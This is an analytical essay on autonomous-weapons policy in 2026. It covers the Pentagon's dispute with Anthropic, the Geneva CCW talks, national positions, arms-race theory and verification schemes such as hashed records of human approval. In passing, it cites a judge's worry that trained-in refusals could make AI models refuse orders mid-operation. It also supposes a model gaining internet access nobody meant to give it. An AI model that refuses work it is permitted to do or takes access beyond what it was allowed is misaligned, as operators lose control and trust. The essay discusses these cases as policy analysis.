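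The June order made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, with waivers of no more than a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that many people regard this clause as a response to the Anthropic case. The order also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

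Anthropic won the first of two court rulings. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim and found that the Pentagon had reasonably treated the company's restrictions as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic said it disagreed and might ask the full court to review the decision. The company was still shut out of military contracts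 at the time of the ruling.

Katsas's argument is stronger against restrictions trained into a model than against those written into a contract. A contract clause cannot stop a computer in the middle of a battle, and a company may have no access to a model that runs on the military's own machines. But developers train models to decline certain requests, and a commander would have good reason to fear that such a model might refuse an order its developers never meant to forbid. The court did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons are wise or whether AI is reliable enough for them, so its ruling is not evidence on either question.

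### What one supplier can withhold

Google faced a similar choice in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The company let its contract expire. The Pentagon turned to other firms, Maven grew much larger, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

A short calculation shows why a single refusal achieves so little. If *n* companies can do a job and each refuses with probability *s*, independently of the others, the government finds no supplier with probability

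*s*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each capable company independently has an even chance of refusing, the government fails half the time with one company and about 3 per cent of the time with five. The June order raises *n*, the number of capable companies, by directing agencies to buy from several suppliers. It also lowers *s*, the chance that each company refuses, by giving companies more to lose if they refuse.

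However, companies do not decide independently. If engineers at all five firms objected to the same use, or the firms adopted a common standard, the firms might refuse together, and the chance of failure would be much closer to *s*. Rivalry makes a joint refusal less likely. Within hours of Trump's ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified military networks. It said the deal prohibited mass domestic surveillance and included "human responsibility for the use of force". Human responsibility is a weaker condition than Anthropic's, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved its target.

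A refusal can also leave the weapons that matter most unaffected. Russia's Molniya drones were apparently meant to recognise targets such as a vehicle or a gas tank, which does not require a large language model. Anthropic's limits would have more effect on software that coordinates many weapons or interprets a commander's broad instructions.

Anthropic had more influence on politics than on the military's supply of AI. Bloomberg Law links the Senate committee's rules to the dispute, and several other members of Congress introduced bills on military AI around the same time. Anthropic's public refusal drew attention to a question that the Pentagon's policy had left vague since 2012. The company had not tried to keep AI out of the targeting process, and its refusal did not do so.

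### China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel

China's declared policy is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it told the CCW meetings that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, defined as those that are lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, so a drone with an off switch would not be covered. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody can stop, so this ban would barely restrict China.

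At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Observers saw only the hardware China wanted to show, and they could not tell from it whether a person must approve an attack. American planners can therefore read the parade as support for almost any estimate of *q*.

Russia openly opposes new rules on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. In a 2024 paper, they insisted that the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia formed a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2025, a year after Ukraine did. Its experimental use of Molniya drones suggests that it is willing to test autonomous target selection in places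 with civilians.

Ukraine has the strongest reasons to automate. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Yet Ukraine also endorsed an American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which calls for human accountability but has no legal force. Its soldiers have mostly used autonomy for the last part of a flight that a person directs. This could be a choice or a limit of the current technology, but Ukraine's tests in Crimea of drones that select their own targets suggest that the technology is a large part of the reason.

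Israel endorsed the same declaration and also prefers existing law to a new treaty. It has a longer record with military autonomy than the other three, including the Harpy, automatic defences against rockets, and software that proposes targets in Gaza. It also exports its systems, and sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s. About ten years later, China sent the weapons back for work that Washington feared would improve them, and the United States objected strongly. A country without its own research programme can therefore buy an autonomous weapon, even from a friend of its main rival.

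None of the four governments has accepted a binding limit that outsiders could verify. Their declarations are compatible with a wide range of conduct, so they are weak evidence either that competition has been contained or that these countries have given up human control. A state that keeps a person in charge of every attack might still oppose a treaty to keep its options open.

### The Geneva conference

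The 128 parties to the CCW ended a week-long review conference on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for this. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up more than three quarters of its members.

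The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections as well as its argument about existing law. Some American allies also stayed out of the campaign for stricter language. The Cove reports that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, and describes Australia's position as permissive and aligned with the American and British positions.

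The CCW decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block what all 98 supporters want. Even if each of 128 states had only a 1 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would pass with probability 0.99<sup>128</sup>, or about 28 per cent. In practice, delegates know in advance who will object, so they weaken the text until the most reluctant government prefers it to no agreement.

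Russia and the United States were reluctant, but they also had a reason to agree to more talks. Doing so kept the subject in the CCW, where either can block the result. When CCW talks produced only weak limits on landmines in the 1990s, supporters of a ban negotiated the Ottawa treaty outside the convention, where no great power had a veto. Other campaigners did the same for cluster munitions in 2008.

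The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Their 2023 mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. They are now supposed to draft the instrument itself. Jurist reports that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

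The word therefore commits governments only to letting the drafting go ahead and considering what the experts recommend. They need not adopt the text, accept a binding form, or pause the development of any weapon in the meantime. A binding protocol would require another consensus decision and would apply only to states that joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to come into force after its adoption in October 1995. At the same pace, rules adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031.

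Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who leads the campaign group Lex International, told the Associated Press that governments were "pushing the can down the road". Thöni is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one. Fihn's complaint matters more if autonomous weapons spread quickly, because a ban is harder to agree on once armies depend on the weapons it would prohibit. States adopted the laser ban by consensus under the same convention, but they did so before any major military had come to rely on those lasers.

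### Predictions and awkward facts

Dafoe's theory of competition and the social-shaping view can each explain much of what happened in 2026, though some facts fit one better than the other.

| What happened | Competition | Institutions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine tested drones that choose targets | Predicted, since both are at war | Awkward, because two different militaries moved the same way |
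| Seven fairly safe countries led the call for a treaty | Predicted, since they risk little | Possible, since several have long campaigned for disarmament |
| The White House cited rivals' conduct without examples | Possible, as anticipation | Predicted, as a belief that creates its own pressure |
| Senators from both parties backed limits during an intense rivalry | Awkward, unless the limits prove weak | Predicted, since Congress wants a say |
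| The Pentagon excluded a supplier whose model it was using in a war | Awkward, since it gave up a useful tool | Predicted, as a fight over authority |
| OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours | Predicted | Possible |

Competition explains the differences between countries' positions fairly well. None of the seven states that proposed the negotiations expects to fight a major war alone, and Panama has no army. Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, has moved fastest towards drones that choose targets. The United States fits this theory less well. It has oceans on two sides and stronger nuclear forces than any other treaty opponent except Russia, yet it resists binding rules as firmly as more exposed countries do. A defender of the theory can answer that the US plans to fight far from home, in places where its radio links may fail.

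Beliefs and institutions explain what happened inside Washington better than rivalry does. If rivalry alone had set policy, the Pentagon would probably have kept Anthropic's model for everything the company allowed and bought another for the rest. Instead, it punished the company and lost access to a leading supplier over uses that the Pentagon's own spokesman said it did not want. Its defenders can reply that a military at war cannot let suppliers bargain over each mission, which is also a competitive argument. But that argument is about control over suppliers, and a government could insist on such control while still requiring a person to approve every attack.

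The revised Directive should make it clearer whether competition or the belief that autonomy is inevitable better explains the Pentagon's choices. Competition will be the better explanation if the Pentagon relaxes its reviews mainly for weapons that have proved effective in Ukraine, such as drones that keep working despite jamming, and the belief will be if it relaxes them for tasks in which no rival has yet gained anything from autonomy.

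## Whether one side can hold back alone

Delegating decisions to AI creates some risks for the state that does it, whatever its rival does. For example, a drone could attack its owner's troops even if the enemy has no drones. If such risks are large, a government can keep requiring human approval without trusting its rivals to do the same. Otherwise, it needs its rivals to hold back too, and it can't easily check whether they do.

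### Caution that needs no agreement

Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines two features of autonomous weapons. They can act faster, which attracts commanders, but they can also leave people with less control over what happens in battle, which gives commanders a reason to resist them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he adds that "militaries want their systems to work", and that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work. He thinks officers may sometimes be more reluctant than their governments, because politicians who expect wars at machine speed will press officers to adopt technology the officers consider unproven.

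NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that is losing slowly has time to negotiate, call for help or change its plan.

Machines also fail differently from people, because those running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. If 100 crews each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, independently of one another, they make an average of one such mistake a day, and the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. If 100 drones run the same software, and on one day in 100 they meet conditions that make all of them choose wrongly, they also average one mistake a day, but the mistakes come 100 at a time. An army can recover from an occasional wrong attack, but it might not recover from 100 attacks on its own vehicles in an afternoon.

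Such a failure could be hard to stop. Defense One (2015) notes that the soldiers who ran the Patriot batteries in 2003 could walk up to a launcher and disable it. A faulty or hacked weapon far from its operators might keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, because a remote off switch works only if the link and the software still work. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, see this danger as a reason for militaries to keep people in the decision chain. The reason is weaker for one-way drones, because each can attack only once.

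Commanders may also worry about the law. A machine can't be prosecuted, so after an unlawful attack, prosecutors would look at the people who approved or deployed the weapon. The United States reviews the legality of its new weapons, and Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that software largely determines whether anyone can show that a weapon behaves predictably enough to pass. But legal risk mainly restrains governments that already take the law seriously, because few states conduct such reviews, as Altmann and Sauer note, and none has to share the results.

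Most of these reasons weaken as machines improve. If tests showed that a drone misidentified fewer targets than its human crew, an officer could no longer object to it because of its errors. Unreliability is a good reason to delay delegation or confine it to simple tasks, but a poor reason to limit it permanently. The danger of escalation is a more lasting reason, because even a reliable weapon can start a fight that nobody wanted.

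### How cautious militaries could still race

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread despite these doubts. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large state programme, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal. Civilian industry supplies much of the rest. The price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Once one leading state deployed such weapons, others could easily follow.

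By one count, ten states had armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, puts the number at around 40. People controlled the weapons on these drones remotely, so these figures show how many states have drones that could be made autonomous, not how many have adopted autonomy.

Autonomous weapons could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two rivals keep swarms of drones close to each other. If one side's drones turn suddenly, or sunlight glinting off one looks like a rocket flame, the other side's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether an attack has begun. A swarm that waits may not survive to respond, so its programmers have a reason to make it fire at once. Neither side can test this encounter beforehand, because that would require the other side's software.

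Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to an accident on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below its competitor's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price by more than a quarter every time both programs updated.

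Military responses could grow in the same way. If one side answers each attack with *x* times as much force and the other with *y* times as much, every full round multiplies the violence by *xy*. If both answer with 10 per cent more force, *xy* is 1.21, and the fighting is nearly seven times as intense after ten rounds. Ten rounds might take days with people in charge, and somebody could call a halt, but software might finish them in seconds.

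But if one side programs its weapons to answer with 20 per cent less force than it received, while the other still answers with 10 per cent more, *xy* is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 and the exchange dies out. One side can therefore damp the loop alone, if it can withstand more damage than it inflicts.

Altmann and Sauer also concede that this kind of escalation arises only when both sides have autonomous weapons. A state that held back alone would therefore avoid the fastest escalation, but it might look like an easier target. They expect swarms to make surprise attacks more tempting, because the attacker risks no soldiers, the drones are cheap and a defender struggles to stop many at once. Holding back alone is therefore safest for a state with strong defences, which could include automatic guns that fire only at incoming machines.

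### The same drone with different software

Governments that cannot safely hold back alone could agree to do so together. Ruben Brekelmans, then Dutch defence minister, called their position a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. They want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a less conscientious enemy will exploit their restraint. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026.

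A promise to keep people in control would be more reassuring if inspectors could check it. Nuclear inspectors once had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how they did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The method worked because the warheads differed physically, whereas a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not only in a box that an operator ticks on a screen.

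Inspecting the software would provide little assurance, because engineers could change it soon afterward and armed forces do not want to show rivals the code that runs their weapons. Cryptography might help a little. Researchers can prove mathematically that a particular AI model produced a particular output, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method that took 803 seconds for one run of a language model. A drone's recognition software can be much smaller, and the proof could wait until after the flight. But the proof would show only which program ran that time, and the drone might carry another.

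Governments have also made fewer new agreements that include independent verification. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Even when governments have a right to inspect, they may not use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a member they suspect of cheating, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place.

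Some bans survive without verification. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) gives the examples of expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. An army gains fairly little by breaking any of these bans. The more useful a weapon is, the more proof countries will want that their rivals are obeying the ban.

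### Limits on targets, places and time

A country can give up less by following a narrower rule, and compliance is sometimes easier to check. Stop Killer Robots (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This could still allow autonomous attacks on missiles, radars and uncrewed vehicles. Investigators could often tell from wreckage and casualties what a weapon had hit, though not always what it had aimed at. The main difficulty is that most tanks and ships have people inside.

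A geographic limit could confine autonomous attacks to the open sea or to a mapped area without civilians. Outsiders can usually see where strikes land. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on believable promises about AI, points out that a weapon with such a limit needs only to determine its own location. That is much simpler than judging whether an enemy has started a war, although the weapon will get its location wrong if an enemy fakes the satellite signals it uses to navigate.

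A time limit reduces the number of things that a weapon can mistake for a target. A drone that flies at speed *v* and watches a strip of ground of width *w* searches an area of

*vwt*

in time *t*. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a strip half a kilometre wide, it searches 25 square kilometres in half an hour but only 5 in six minutes. Suppose that each square kilometre holds one civilian vehicle, and that the software has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a military one. The longer search then produces 0.5 mistakes on average and the shorter one 0.1. An army might adopt this limit for its own benefit, since wrong attacks waste drones. Rivals could hardly verify it, because a timer is just more software.

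States could also ban particular uses. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among leading powers to limit encounters between swarms and to rule out autonomous attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that any capable state would accept losing military power. They are probably right about swarms but too pessimistic about nuclear forces, because a state that attacks those forces risks nuclear retaliation.

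In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes a less demanding "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Militaries would share information about the AI systems they deploy to make accidents less likely to escalate. The agreement would need no inspections because it would not limit any weapon.

### Records of human approval

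In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva discussed a draft treaty text that included a paragraph on human control and judgment. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the paragraph called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person can assess whether an attack is legal. To check compliance with such a rule, outsiders would need evidence of what that person saw and did.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to collect this evidence. Their scheme checks afterwards whether a person controlled each attack, and does not try to prove that a drone cannot attack by itself.

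1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The drone records when it fired.
2. A program turns each record into a short code called a hash. Changing any part of the record would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A device called a "glass box" stores the hash and the time. The name reflects the fact that its design is public.
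4. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its code to a second glass box on the drone, which shows that the two were in contact. The command must have an earlier time than the shot.
5. An international organisation collects the codes, while the state keeps the records.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for some of the records and computes their hashes again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the records.

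Inspectors would not need to check every attack. If a share *f* of recorded attacks lacked human control, and inspectors examined *n* records at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *f* is 1 per cent, examining 300 records gives them a 95 per cent chance. Altmann suggests they could also pick suspicious cases, such as a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

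The scheme deals better with altered records than with missing ones. A state that wanted to cheat could use drones without glass boxes, and inspectors could not track every drone in a large war. Jamming would also cause trouble for honest crews, because a drone that loses its link cannot receive the station's code. The rules would have to specify whether a target that the operator chose before the link failed counts as approved. The record also cannot prove that an operator thought carefully, but it could show how long the operator looked at the target, which outsiders could not establish in the dispute over Israel's Lavender system.

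Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to test the equipment and study ways to cheat. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. States could begin without a treaty by giving their codes to a trusted intermediary. One government could do this alone and would then have evidence to answer a false accusation, but its rivals would still not know what its other drones could do.

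### Promises about more powerful AI

A government may also fear what a rival will do after winning the race. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. States that were not persuaded might attack before the United States had such a system. The strategy Patell and Guest call "restraint" would limit how the United States used its advantage, but it could still develop the AI.

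A promise proves little, because a state that planned to attack would make the same one. Spending money to show good faith does not help much either. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by using its advantage and has already spent 30 to look peaceful. It ends with 70 if it attacks and −30 if it holds back, so it attacks, as it would after spending any other amount. A penalty for breaking its promise could change its mind, but the penalty would have to be at least 100.

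Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be large enough to deter it, since a state with overwhelming power might no longer care what others thought. Leaders also change, so other governments may not trust that a president's promise, even a sincere one, will last after that president leaves office.

They are more hopeful when rivals are unsure what will happen, because a commitment can then prevent a war without being fully believable. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 if the United States used such an advantage against it, and 20 by fighting a war to prevent that. It would fight if it put the risk above 20 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it, the risk is 25 per cent and the rival would attack. If American commitments reduced the chance of use to 30 per cent,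 the risk would fall to 15 per cent and the rival would not attack.

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest measures such as training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more say over the use of force. They also suggest updating Directive 3000.09, but warn that rivals might take an update as a sign of new American capabilities. Their more speculative ideas include keeping American AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its word, and building a mechanism that would automatically disable important American systems after an American first strike. The mechanism would remove people from a grave decision, and an enemy might trigger it with false evidence.

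A state gains much less by breaking a promise about drones than it would by dominating its rivals, so a smaller penalty could be enough to deter it. But a penalty works only if somebody notices the breach, and a change of software is hard to detect.

### What a company's pause would show

AI companies face a similar choice when they compete to build more capable models. Suppose one of them stops training for two weeks because a model has gained internet access that nobody meant to give it. This would show that competition does not rule out every pause. A developer that fears its own system has a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors do, much as an air force may ground a type of aircraft after a crash.

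If a company paused briefly to fix a particular problem, that would be weak evidence that it could hold back for longer, because it could expect to resume soon. It might not be willing to stop for a year, or while a competitor was overtaking it. An army that pauses during a war also risks more than a company does, since it may lose a battle rather than customers.

A law could make restraint last longer, for example by requiring every developer to pass outside tests and wait a fixed time before training a much stronger model.

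Such a law would make it easier for an American company to hold back, because its domestic rivals would have to wait too. It would not bind Chinese competitors, and no legislature can impose a similar rule on rival states. Training the largest models also takes big data centres, which outsiders can find more easily than new software on a drone.

### Which theory supports which remedy

The case for each remedy depends partly on what drives the adoption of technology.

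| Remedy | Account that most supports it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verified agreements and better defences | Military-economic adaptationism | They reduce what a state loses by holding back |
| Strict tests, clear definitions and independent estimates of rivals | Social shaping | Organisations and beliefs determine which weapons seem necessary |
| Links, timers and boundaries built into weapons | Technological politics | Equipment carries its makers' choices into battle |
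| Limits set before armies place large orders | Technological momentum | Money and habits make later changes harder |
| Incident agreements and regular reviews | Winner's account of drift | People need to notice effects that nobody intended |

If adaptationism is right, a government that relies only on its own rules will probably relax them once a capable rival gains enough from autonomy. But if the government waits for a treaty and social shaping is right, it will waste the years in which its own purchases matter most.

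Some remedies make sense under either account, including strict testing and links that resist jamming. Neither would help much against a rival with reliable weapons and secret software in a fight that lasts seconds. In such a fight, a government that wanted to keep human approval would need a defence that worked without it, or would have to accept a greater risk of losing.
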